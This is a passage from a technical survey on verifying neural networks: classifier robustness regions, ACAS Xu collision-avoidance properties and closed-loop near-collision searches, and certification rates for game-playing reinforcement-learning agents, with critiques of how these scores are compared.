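The paper's own measure of this problem, the share of boxes that verified and contain a reworded sentence from the opposite class, is much lower. In the worst case, it was three of the 3,400 robot boxes, or 0.09%. Only about 744 of those boxes verified, so the rate among verified boxes is 0.4%. The measure also leaves out boxes that failed to verify, where sentences with a different correct label would do the most to prevent a proof. Because it uses only rewordings of sentences from the opposite class, it cannot detect rewordings of robot questions that are no longer robot questions.

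Images make it easier to check how often a counterexample is a real error. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for digit classifiers. Some altered images of a 0 looked like a 6, so it was reasonable for the network to label them 6. For one network at a radius of 0.03, manual inspection found that the new label was reasonable for 79 of 695 counterexamples, or 11%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its own counts.) For one CIFAR-10 network, the figure was 35 of 615, or about 6%.

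They then changed the property to allow any label that at least three of nine other classifiers gave the original image. This raised the number of verified regions for the digit network only from 294 to 307 out of 993, even though 79 counterexamples had been reasonable. In most of those regions, the verifier found another counterexample, with a label the new rule did not allow. A questionable counterexample therefore does not show that the network is robust in the rest of the region. The new rule also has drawbacks, because the network may switch freely between the allowed labels and the other classifiers can be wrong about which labels are reasonable.

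Sometimes verification fails because the network is clearly wrong. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tried to verify three classifiers meant to detect harmful prompts, using regions built around the vectors of known harmful prompts. All three failed, and each gave some of the original harmful prompts scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the detection threshold. Those errors are on real text, so the empty space in the regions cannot explain them.

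### Restricting regions to likely inputs

One remedy is to learn which inputs are likely and verify only those. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, do this with a flow model, a reversible network that turns random noise into realistic data. It works as follows:

1. Choose a noise distribution in which the probability density depends only on the sum of the absolute values of the numbers, and falls as this sum grows. The densest part of the distribution is then a simple region in which the sum stays below a limit.
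2. Train the flow model to turn this noise into images. Its design ensures that it stretches or shrinks volumes by the same factor everywhere, so the densest noise becomes the images that the model considers most likely.
3. Join the flow model to the classifier and verify the combined network on the noise region.

The user can set the limit so that the region contains any chosen share q of the model's probability. In tests on digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, the team looked for images that a classifier labelled 7 or 8 with low confidence. With the flow model, the verifier returned counterexamples that looked like digits instead of meaningless noise, which makes them more useful for finding real weaknesses.

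Proofs were harder to obtain. The team used q = 1%, so 99% of the images the flow model generates lie outside the region. They proved the property on only part of this region, because ERAN's method could not represent its shape exactly. When they enlarged the part to be verified, Marabou reached its 200-second time limit on a size that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds.

The result also depends on the flow model. If the model assigns a low probability to a rare but real kind of input, the region excludes that input, and a successful proof does not reveal the omission. Abu Zaid and colleagues did not test text. A flow model trained on sentence vectors could exclude much of the empty space, but a vector to which it assigns a high probability might still not correspond to a sentence.

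### Searching for the largest region that verifies

Another approach is to derive the region from the network. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts at a data point and calculates its critical radius from the nearest counterexample. It then finds further counterexamples in several directions, moves the centre to their average and repeats until the radius stops changing. A second version covers as much of the verifiable space as possible with many overlapping balls. On a small network that predicts power flows from three inputs, moving the centre gave radii three to nine times those of the baseline methods.

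The search must find the nearest counterexample at each step, or the ball will be too large and will contain an error. For larger networks, the team used a faster method that is guaranteed to find the nearest counterexample only under some conditions. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its answers were within 0.004 of the best possible.

The guarantee for a correctly calculated ball is valid no matter how the search found the ball. This can help an engineer who needs to know where a network is safe to use. But the method chooses each region because it verifies, so 100% of the regions are verified by construction. That figure can't be compared with the percentage verified among regions that researchers fixed in advance.

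The size of the ball is also an unfair score. In the earlier example of two policies on a line from −1 to 1, the trained policy switches actions at 0 and the baseline at 0.5, so their largest verifiable intervals have radii of 0.5 and 0.75. The baseline would score higher even if 0 were the right place to switch, and a policy that always went left would score higher than both, with a radius of 1.

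For text, moving the centre creates a further problem: a cube around a sentence's vector contains at least that sentence, but a ball that has moved away from it may contain none. Coverage is still a meaningful score if researchers fix the regions first and then count how many new, correctly labelled sentences fall inside them. An empty ball would then score zero however large it was, because the new sentences had no influence on the choice of regions.

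## Aircraft collision avoidance: single decisions verified, whole encounters unsafe

For a controller that reads a few physical quantities, a box of distances, angles and speeds consists of situations that could occur, whereas most points in a region of sentence vectors correspond to no sentence. Engineers can therefore use their knowledge of the task to choose regions and state the right action for each. The best-known networks of this kind belong to ACAS Xu, a system that gives an unmanned aircraft turning instructions when another aircraft comes close. Researchers proved that these networks meet most of the requirements experts wrote for them, but later found that the same networks can steer an aircraft into a near collision.

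### 45 networks in place of a table

The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the other one the intruder. ACAS Xu reads seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured anticlockwise from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second
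- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their separation in altitude
- the previous advisory

It then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left or weak right (1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second).

The designers first calculated the expected cost of each advisory in each state and stored the results in a lookup table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) replaced such a table with neural networks and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. In the paper's simulations, this also made the system safer and more efficient.

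The version that verification researchers use has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through 300 ReLU neurons and returns a score for each advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The networks are the trained policy, and the table they imitate is the natural baseline.

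### Ten boxes written by hand

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks and tests them with a new verifier. Each property specifies a box of states, the networks it applies to and a condition on those networks' scores.

Property 3, for example, concerns an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the ownship. With angles in radians, its box is

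1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

In the tested input region, the intruder is within 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and its heading is within 2.4 degrees of directly opposite. "Clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score in this region, so the network has to advise a turn. The verifier proved this for all 42 networks tested.

The box contains infinitely many states but fills only about one forty-millionth of the operating range by volume, since distances run up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The required turn also achieves little there, because the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and pass each other in under a second, in which time a strong turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance below 500 feet at the same altitude, so if the two aircraft are level,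 no advisory given in this box can prevent one.

| Property | Situation and requirement | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unresolved |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
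| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unresolved |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |
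| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away, on a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

If each pairing of a property with a network counts as one test, the verifier proved 130 of 171 tests and left five unresolved, so the property holds in 76.0% to 78.9% of them. That percentage has little meaning, because property 2 accounts for 35 of the 36 violations and property 8 for the other. The set of tests has also changed since then, as Ladner and colleagues apply properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks in the 2026 verification competition, bringing the total to 186.

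Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8, however, confirmed a known difference between the network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also tested ordinary local robustness on one network around five arbitrary states. The advisory provably stayed the same around three of them at a radius of 0.05, and around all five at 0.025.

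### Searching backwards from a collision

All of these properties are step-wise. Marzari and colleagues define the closed-loop property as follows:

for every starting state s₀ in X₀ and every time t ≥ 0, sₜ is not in S_unsafe.

Each state sₜ results from the previous state, the policy's advisory, and the movement of both aircraft. The set X₀ therefore covers only the start of the encounter, and later states depend on the policy's decisions.

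In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove this property for the 45 networks. The starting states are those in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, and the unsafe states are near mid-air collisions. They assumed nearly ideal conditions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that keeps its speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A real system faces worse conditions, so a failure under these assumptions is serious, and a proof would be only a first step.

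The search runs backwards in time:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells by position, heading and speed. Record for each cell the last advisory and whether the aircraft were flying level or converging in altitude.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly which states one second earlier would lead into it under that advisory.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Keep only the points where it really gives that advisory.
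4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to this cell. If one lies more than 60,760 feet out, the search has found an unsafe encounter.
5. Replay that encounter on the original system without rounding. If the near collision disappears, halve the size of the cells and search again.

The method only runs the networks and does not bound their outputs, so it avoids the loose bounds that limit other verifiers. However, a proof applies to a modified system that rounds its inputs to the grid, and it does not guarantee that the original system is safe. Bak and Tran proved that repeated refinement eventually either shows a rounded system to be safe or finds a real near collision in the original.

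The near collisions filled 1,267,200 cells, each 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees wide. The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed on it.

### An encounter outside every box

In one of these encounters, the aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100. The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, behind the ownship and to its left, on a heading 17 degrees to the right of the ownship's.

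Based on their starting positions and speeds, if both aircraft flew straight, the intruder would cross behind the ownship and pass about 4,260 feet away. The system advises "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then a weak right turn when the aircraft are 54,540 feet apart. It keeps advising right turns for the next 54 seconds, 49 weak and five strong, which turn the ownship through 88.5 degrees and into the intruder's path. The encounter ends with the aircraft 254 feet apart.

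No state in this encounter lies in any of the ten boxes. Properties 1 to 4 require an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second. Property 5 requires an intruder speed of at most 400 feet per second, and property 6 requires the aircraft to have nearly opposite headings. The other four apply to networks that the system doesn't use when the aircraft are level.

Adding more boxes would not easily solve the problem. A weak right turn at 54,540 feet is not wrong in itself, because it changes the heading by only 1.5 degrees a second and a later advisory could undo it. To forbid it, an engineer would first need to know where the following advisories lead, which requires closed-loop verification. Proofs of local robustness would not help either. Even if they showed that small sensor errors could not change the "weak right" advisory at any of these states, the aircraft would still collide.

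Other encounters failed for different reasons. In one, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the slow ownship still could not get clear. In another, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as θ passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

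### How the range of speeds changes the verdict

Closed-loop verification also needs a region, namely the set of encounters it considers. When the full range failed, Bak and Tran tried narrower ones.

| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | near collisions in the original system |
| 950–1,000 | 0–1,200 | near collision in the original system |
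| 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | rounded system proved safe |
| 200 | 185 | rounded system proved safe |

A study limited to either of the last two rows would have reported a safe system. The speeds in the last row come from an earlier closed-loop proof for HorizontalCAS (HCAS), a simplified open-source system related to ACAS Xu. That proof took 227 hours of processor time, while the backward search took about a minute on the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds.

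The proofs can miss a dangerous approach because the search checks the distance only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. The failure in the second row involves aircraft converging in altitude, so the system switches networks as τ falls. Bak and Tran give 50 seconds as the sixth value of τ, whereas Katz and colleagues give 40 seconds. A different switching time might change that encounter, but it can't affect the level encounters.

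Random testing would probably have missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated level encounters, drawing the starting states uniformly from the full range. Each batch contained about 17 near collisions. The fastest ownship in these near collisions flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a level near collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were converging in altitude, there were only about seven near collisions in all 150 million simulations.

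### Is the lookup table any better?

Bak and Tran do not report running the lookup table on these encounters, so their results show that the networks are unsafe, but not that replacing the table with networks made the system less safe. The table might fail in some of the same encounters, especially where the system's limited range leaves too little time to turn.

Replaying the unsafe encounters with the table would take little computation, but the comparison would be unfair to the networks, because the search selected encounters in which they fail. Suppose the table and the networks each fail in ten of a million encounters, but never in the same ones. The table would then avoid failure in all ten replayed encounters, even though it fails as often as the networks overall.

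A fair comparison would run the backward search on both systems, which is possible because the method only needs to look up an advisory for each grid point. It would then estimate how often each system fails on encounters chosen without reference to either. Both systems would need the same assumptions about flight and the same definition of a near collision, and the table would need a fixed rule for states between its grid points, such as using the nearest one. Running the same encounters with a policy that never turns would show which near collisions a system itself causes.

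The published evidence about the lookup table so far concerns single decisions. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with lookup tables. The networks agreed in 92% to 99% of states where the table's entry is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn. An average over all states would hide the lower agreement on turns, because "clear of conflict" covers much of the table. Some of the disagreement may arise because these tables, which have ten values of τ, are not the version that the networks learned from.

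Boniol and colleagues also checked the hand-written properties on the tables and found that four of the ten fail for some previous advisories. They conclude that requirements proved for the networks do not hold for the system the networks imitate. Their evidence is weaker than it seems. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but the compressed tables they used store only the chosen advisory, so they cannot have checked these properties as originally written. Properties 5 and 7 fail only after previous advisories to which Katz and colleagues did not apply them. Within the original scope, the tables satisfy all eight properties that concern the advisory, including property 8, which the network violates.

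Even these positive results cover only grid points. The tables have 39 values for the intruder's heading, about 9.5 degrees apart if evenly spaced, but the box for property 3 spans only 2.4 degrees. A box may therefore contain very few grid points, and the system may round a state inside the box to a grid point outside it.

Another approach is to make the networks agree with the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) combines a network with a small table of the grid points where the network errs, and the system checks that small table first. The combined system matches the full table at every grid point, so it also allows any unsafe encounters that the full table allows. The paper tests the method on HCAS, with both speeds fixed at 200 feet per second, and on its vertical counterpart VCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend.

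### Closed-loop work since 2022

No closed-loop result on the 45 networks seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The recent studies of these networks examine single decisions, as does the 2026 competition.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) later analysed VCAS in closed loop and found unsafe advisories in six of its networks, each after about four to five and a half hours of computation. In one example, after the system had told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network advised a descent at that rate.

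According to Marzari and colleagues, such results are rare partly because closed-loop verification has no standard benchmarks and the number of states to consider grows quickly along a trajectory.

### Measuring the unsafe share of a region

A property counts as violated if it fails for at least one state in the box, whether it fails for one in a billion or half of them. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) selected five of more than 250 agents trained to move around obstacles. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found unsafe inputs for each. Because the verdicts are identical, they don't help anyone choose between the agents.

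A third way to report is to measure how much of the box is bad. If X is the box and Y is the set of forbidden outputs, the bad states are

Γ = {x in X : f(x) is in Y},

and the unsafe share is the volume of Γ divided by the volume of X. Marzari and colleagues call the search for Γ enumeration-based verification. It also shows where the bad states lie, so developers can retrain the policy there or add a safeguard. Finding Γ exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the network's depth and the number of inputs.

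Approximate methods are much faster. ε-ProVe, which Corsi and colleagues use, splits the box into smaller ones and tests random states in each. If it finds no violation in a small box, it provisionally counts that box as safe. Otherwise it splits the box again or counts all of it as unsafe. Corsi and colleagues then run the verifier Marabou on the provisionally safe boxes, because sampling can miss violations.

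In their survey, Marzari and colleagues compare several methods on VCAS and Dubins rejoin, another flight task. Coverage is the part of the unsafe set that a method finds.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
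| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, giving up about a tenth of the coverage makes the calculation roughly 500 to 20,000 times faster. On two simpler control tasks, coverage was between 75% and 77%.

Incomplete coverage can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose 10% of the box is unsafe for one policy and 9.5% for another. If the method finds 75% of the first unsafe set and 85% of the second, it reports 7.5% and 8.1%, so the second policy wrongly appears less safe. Missing part of the unsafe set makes a policy look safer than it is. A method that instead proves parts of the box safe and counts the rest as unsafe errs in the other direction.

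Even an exact share depends on the full input range it is measured over. In Bak and Tran's simulations of level flight, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a near collision. In all of these, the ownship flew at 452 feet per second or less and the intruder at 928 or more. These speed combinations make up only 7.3% of the full range. If the simulations had covered only them, the rate would have been about one in 6,400.

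The choice of coordinates also affects the results. States with an intruder within 6,076 feet make up 10% of the operating range when measured by distance and angle, but 1% when measured by position on a map, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. A policy that fails mainly at close range therefore looks worse when measured by distance and angle.

Real traffic is not spread evenly over the range, so the unsafe share also does not give the probability of meeting an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates property 2, given an assumed distribution of inputs. It describes the property as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory, but the original requirement from Katz and colleagues forbids it from being the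 worst, so the bounds may not apply to that requirement.

Bak and Tran cite earlier simulations of whole encounters that drew on recorded aircraft manoeuvres and included sensor noise. Near collisions in those simulations had a probability of about one in 10,000, almost nine times the rate in Bak and Tran's own encounters, which were evenly spread and had no noise. The states an aircraft reaches in operation also depend on the policy's earlier advisories, so two policies with the same share of unsafe states can enter those states at very different rates.

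## Game-playing agents: regions around the states each agent visits

Researchers who verify game-playing agents usually let the agent play and build input regions around the states it reaches. Each region surrounds a situation that occurs in play, unlike a hand-written box for ACAS Xu. But two agents that play differently reach different states, so they are tested on different regions. The agent with the higher verified robustness score may make more robust decisions, or it may visit more states where robustness is easy to prove.

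### The action certification rate

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, scored agents by their action certification rate. (Papers shorten this to ACR, which also stands for average certified radius in work on randomized smoothing.) It is a verified share whose centres come from the agent's own play:

1. Let the agent play and record what it observes at each decision.
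2. Build a box around each observation, in which every pixel can change by up to the radius.
3. Use a verifier to check whether the agent's action provably stays the same throughout the box.
4. Divide the number of proofs by the number of decisions.

The agents are deep Q-networks, or DQNs. A DQN estimates the total future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Let Q(s, a) be the estimate for action a in state s, and let a* be the action the agent takes. The verifier calculates an upper bound on

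Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)

over all observations ŝ in the box. If this bound is below zero for every other action a, no change within the radius can make the agent switch. As with local robustness of a classifier, the proof doesn't require a* to be a good action.

The rate makes sense only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. A simulated robot that sets the force in each joint will almost always change its action slightly when its observation changes, so Zhang and colleagues instead bound how much the action changes.

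Each proof covers only one step, but a rate of 100% means that no disturbance can change the episode's total reward, provided the game's random events stay the same. The first action cannot change, so the game moves to the same second state as before. The second action is also fixed there, and so on to the end.

This holds only for the episodes the agent played. Zhang and colleagues got a rate of 100% over 50 episodes of Pong, a table-tennis game, but they point out that this does not cover every starting condition. The game starts at random, and nobody can list all the possible starts. If the 50 starts were independent, we can be 95% confident that at most 5.8% of starts lead to an episode with an unproved decision.

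When fewer than 100% of decisions are proved, the guarantee for the whole episode weakens quickly. If n decisions are unproved and each could go m ways, finding the worst outcome requires checking mⁿ courses of the game (the paper prints nᵐ). In an episode of 2,000 decisions with two possible actions at each unproved one, a rate of 99.8% leaves 16 courses to check, while 98.4% leaves more than four billion. These figures are too low if the new courses contain further unproved decisions.

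### Scores from 2020 to 2025

Zhang and colleagues used four Atari games and a radius of 1/255, which is one brightness step. Their method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty in training when a disturbance within the radius could change the agent's action. Three later papers reported rates for the same games at the same radius:

- Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL-DQN. It calculates a range for each action's value under disturbance and penalises overlap between the ranges of good and bad actions.
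- Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, introduced SortRL, whose network has a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change. They also list results for WocaR-DQN, which trains on an estimate of the worst-case reward.
- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, introduced CAR-DQN, which gives more weight to the observations where a disturbance causes the largest errors.

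| Agent | Source of the score | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Zhang and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |
| SA-DQN | Oikarinen and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 60.2% |
| RADIAL-DQN | Oikarinen and colleagues | 89.4% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| WocaR-DQN | Nie and colleagues | 59.1% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| SortRL-DQN | Nie and colleagues | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.98% |
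| CAR-DQN | Li and colleagues | 98.5% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 94.7% |

A standard DQN scored zero in all four games when Oikarinen and colleagues tested it.

The ranking depends on the game. SA-DQN's rate is about 11 percentage points higher than RADIAL-DQN's in Pong and 39 points lower in RoadRunner. Rates for the same method also vary between papers. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN's rate was 47.5% in the original paper and 60.2% in the retest, although its average reward barely differed (44,638 and 45,870). The cause could be different episodes, another copy of the network or different bounds. The tables give no margin of error for the rate, so a reader can't tell whether a gap of that size is unusual.

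The choice of states may also differ. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), the conference version of Li and colleagues' paper, counts frames from games in which an attacker disturbs the observations. When the attacker changes the agent's action, the agent may reach states it would not have reached otherwise. So the rate also depends on the attack, even though each proof covers every possible disturbance.

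### How an agent's play changes its test

The rate can be written as a weighted average over states:

rate(π) = Σₛ d_π(s) c_π(s).

Here d_π(s) is the share of policy π's decisions that occur in state s. The other factor, c_π(s), is 1 if the verifier proves that the decision in s is robust and 0 otherwise. Replacing the policy changes both factors, but only c_π describes how the policy responds to disturbances.

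The choice of states matters because robustness is easier to prove at some states than at others. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) used randomized smoothing to calculate a certified radius for each decision in a game. In Pong, the radius stayed low while the ball flew from the serve towards the opponent, grew slowly after the opponent's return, and grew quickly as the ball came near the agent. It dropped sharply when the opponent missed and the ball left the screen. All the training methods they tested produced periodic patterns of this kind.

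Suppose a verifier proves that 95% of an agent's decisions are robust while the ball approaches and 55% at other times. If the ball approaches in half of all frames, the agent's overall rate is 75%. If a second agent has the same two percentages but the ball approaches in only 30% of its frames, its overall rate is 67%. The difference of eight percentage points comes entirely from how often the ball approaches in each agent's games. The better player could even have the lower rate, since an agent that wins points quickly may spend more of its time on serves.

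Wu and colleagues attribute the low radius after a serve to the agent having nothing critical to do yet. An unproved decision at that stage may have no effect on the score, but it lowers the rate as much as one that could make the agent miss the ball. This may be why WocaR-DQN won every point in Pong under attack at 1/255 despite a rate of only 59.1%.

In other games, the fragile decisions are the important ones. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) studied a taxi that picks up a passenger on a grid and drives them to a destination. Starting from one state, the study changed one feature at a time, such as the taxi's position or the destination, and collected all the connected states in which the agent takes the same action.

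| Situation | Stage of training | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi at the passenger | untrained | drives into a wall | 9 |
| Taxi at the passenger | fully trained | picks up the passenger | 3 |
| Taxi on its way to the passenger | half trained | drives the wrong way | 1 |
| Taxi on its way to the passenger | fully trained | drives the right way | 125 |

Training shrank the first region because picking up is only right on the passenger's square, and it enlarged the second because driving south is right in many states. Two situations are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show why a large region is not always a good sign. A poor agent can also go untested on a hard decision. For example, a taxi that never finds the passenger doesn't reach the pickup decision, so its rate doesn't include it.

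Li and colleagues argue that in complex games a small disturbance almost never changes which action is best. If they are right, a perfect Atari agent could score close to 100% under a disturbance of one brightness step. The argument does not apply to larger changes, such as moving the taxi one square, because a perfect agent then has to change its action.

### Testing both agents on both sets of states

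A direct way to separate the policy's effect on verified robustness from the effect of the states it visits is to record the states each agent visits, then run the verifier on both agents in the regions around both sets of states.

| | States visited by A | States visited by B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 72% |
| Agent B | 88% | 70% |

The usual method would test each agent on its own states and find a gap of 20 points, with A at 90% and B at 70%. When both are tested on the same states, whether A's or B's, A leads by only two points. Both agents score 18 points lower on B's states than on A's, so 18 of the 20 points come from the states and two from the policies.

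In general, write R(A, S_B) for A's share on the states that B visits. The gap splits into

R(A, S_A) − R(B, S_B) = [R(A, S_A) − R(B, S_A)] + [R(B, S_A) − R(B, S_B)].

The first bracket compares the policies on A's states, and the second compares the two sets of states for B. One could instead compare the policies on B's states. Both versions give 2 and 18 in this example, but they can differ. Suppose A scored 60% on B's states instead of 72%, and B scored 80% on A's states instead of 88%. A would then lead by ten points on A's states, and B would lead by ten on B's. Each agent would be more robust than the other on the states it usually visits, so a paper should report all four numbers instead of naming a winner.

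The main objection to testing an agent around another agent's states is that it may never reach some of them. Its network may not have been trained on those states, and a failed proof there has no consequence in play. Elashkin and Grumberg note that their regions can also contain states the agent could never reach from its starting point. The objection is sound when assessing how an agent behaves in use, since its own states are the right ones for that. But showing that one policy is more robust than another requires a common set of states, and the other agent's states at least occur in that agent's games.

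Comparing five agents this way takes 25 tests per game instead of five. The agents also need to accept the same observations, or a frame recorded by one might not be a valid input for another. According to the 2024 conference paper, the official version of WocaR-DQN prepares the game's images differently from SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, so the paper's team rebuilt the method before comparing it.

Another option is to test every agent on one shared set of states from a third source, such as a human player or a standard DQN. This needs only one test per agent, but the choice of source can give one agent an advantage. For example, Nie and colleagues trained SortRL to imitate a standard agent on 100,000 states that the standard agent had visited. A shared set from that agent would closely resemble SortRL's training data, whereas the other agents learned from their own games.

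Either way, counting frames overstates the amount of evidence. Successive frames are almost identical, and Wu and colleagues found that successive points in Pong were highly similar. As with the Mars tiles cut from a few large images, thousands of frames may contain only a few distinct situations. Researchers should therefore calculate the margin of error from differences between whole episodes. That margin could easily be larger than a two-point lead like A's.

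### Matching reward and training budget

A robust agent can be a mediocre player. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, SA-DQN had a rate of 100% and an average reward of 30.0, while RADIAL-DQN had 99.8% and 33.2. Ranking them by rate would put SA-DQN first by 0.2 percentage points, even though RADIAL-DQN's reward was almost 11% higher. Even an agent that always takes the same action has a rate of 100%, just as a constant classifier gets the largest possible radius under randomized smoothing.

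An agent that ignores its observations can even do better under attack than one that uses them. Zhang and colleagues constructed a game with three states in which the best policy earns 100 without disturbances. That policy earns nothing if an attacker can make any state look like any other. Choosing actions at random in every state earns 50 with or without the attacker.

Researchers can control for skill by comparing agents with equal reward, for example by picking versions from different points in training. This rules out agents that are robust only because they hardly respond to the game. But two agents can earn the same reward in different ways, so they may still visit different states. Reward also stops being informative once agents reach the maximum. In Pong, the standard DQN, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN all win 21 to 0 without an attack, but their rates range from zero to 100%.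 And if one training method produces better players, matching on reward means testing weaker agents than that method can produce.

Comparisons should also account for training budgets. In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues trained all their agents for 4.5 million steps, starting from the same standard network. This is fairer than copying scores from papers with different training lengths. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, trained their simulated robots for about 4.1 million steps, roughly twice as long as Zhang and colleagues did for two of the same tasks. But the same number of steps can take different amounts of computing time. Li and colleagues report that their training took about 27 hours for SA-DQN, 20 for WocaR-DQN, 14 for CAR-DQN and 12 for RADIAL-DQN. In equal time, RADIAL-DQN could have trained on more than twice as many frames as SA-DQN.

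Tuning can matter more than training time. One setting in CAR-DQN controls how strongly training concentrates on the observations with the largest errors. The table shows the results for three of the values that Li and colleagues tried in RoadRunner:

| Weight in training | Average reward | Action certification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest error in each batch | 25,160 | 0.7% |
| More weight on larger errors | 49,500 | 94.7% |
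| Equal weight on all errors | 40,890 | 94.0% |

Results were similar across a wide range of intermediate values, but a researcher who had tried only the first value in the table would have concluded that the method fails in this game. The setting also mattered for Li and colleagues' simulated robots. For a walking robot, three values gave worst-case rewards of 1,098, 4,303 and 1,362 across six attacks. The main comparison reported the 4,303, far above the best competing method's 1,064, but either of the other values would have led by less than 300. The competing methods may also have had better settings, so a fair comparison would try the same number of settings for every method.

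Giving each method the same number of attempts can still favour one that has few settings or happens to start from good ones. Plotting each method's best result against the number of attempts would show this advantage, as long as the researchers choose the settings on different episodes from those in the final test. They also need to train each method with several seeds, for the same reasons as with image classifiers. For their robots, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per setting with one algorithm, because results vary widely between runs.

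### Lower bounds on the total reward

Most users care more about how much a changed action reduces the reward than about whether the action changes. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore proposed the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, a verifier lists the actions that a disturbance might cause, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated value, and the game continues from there. Because this method follows the consequences of each action, harmless changes don't lower the measured reward.

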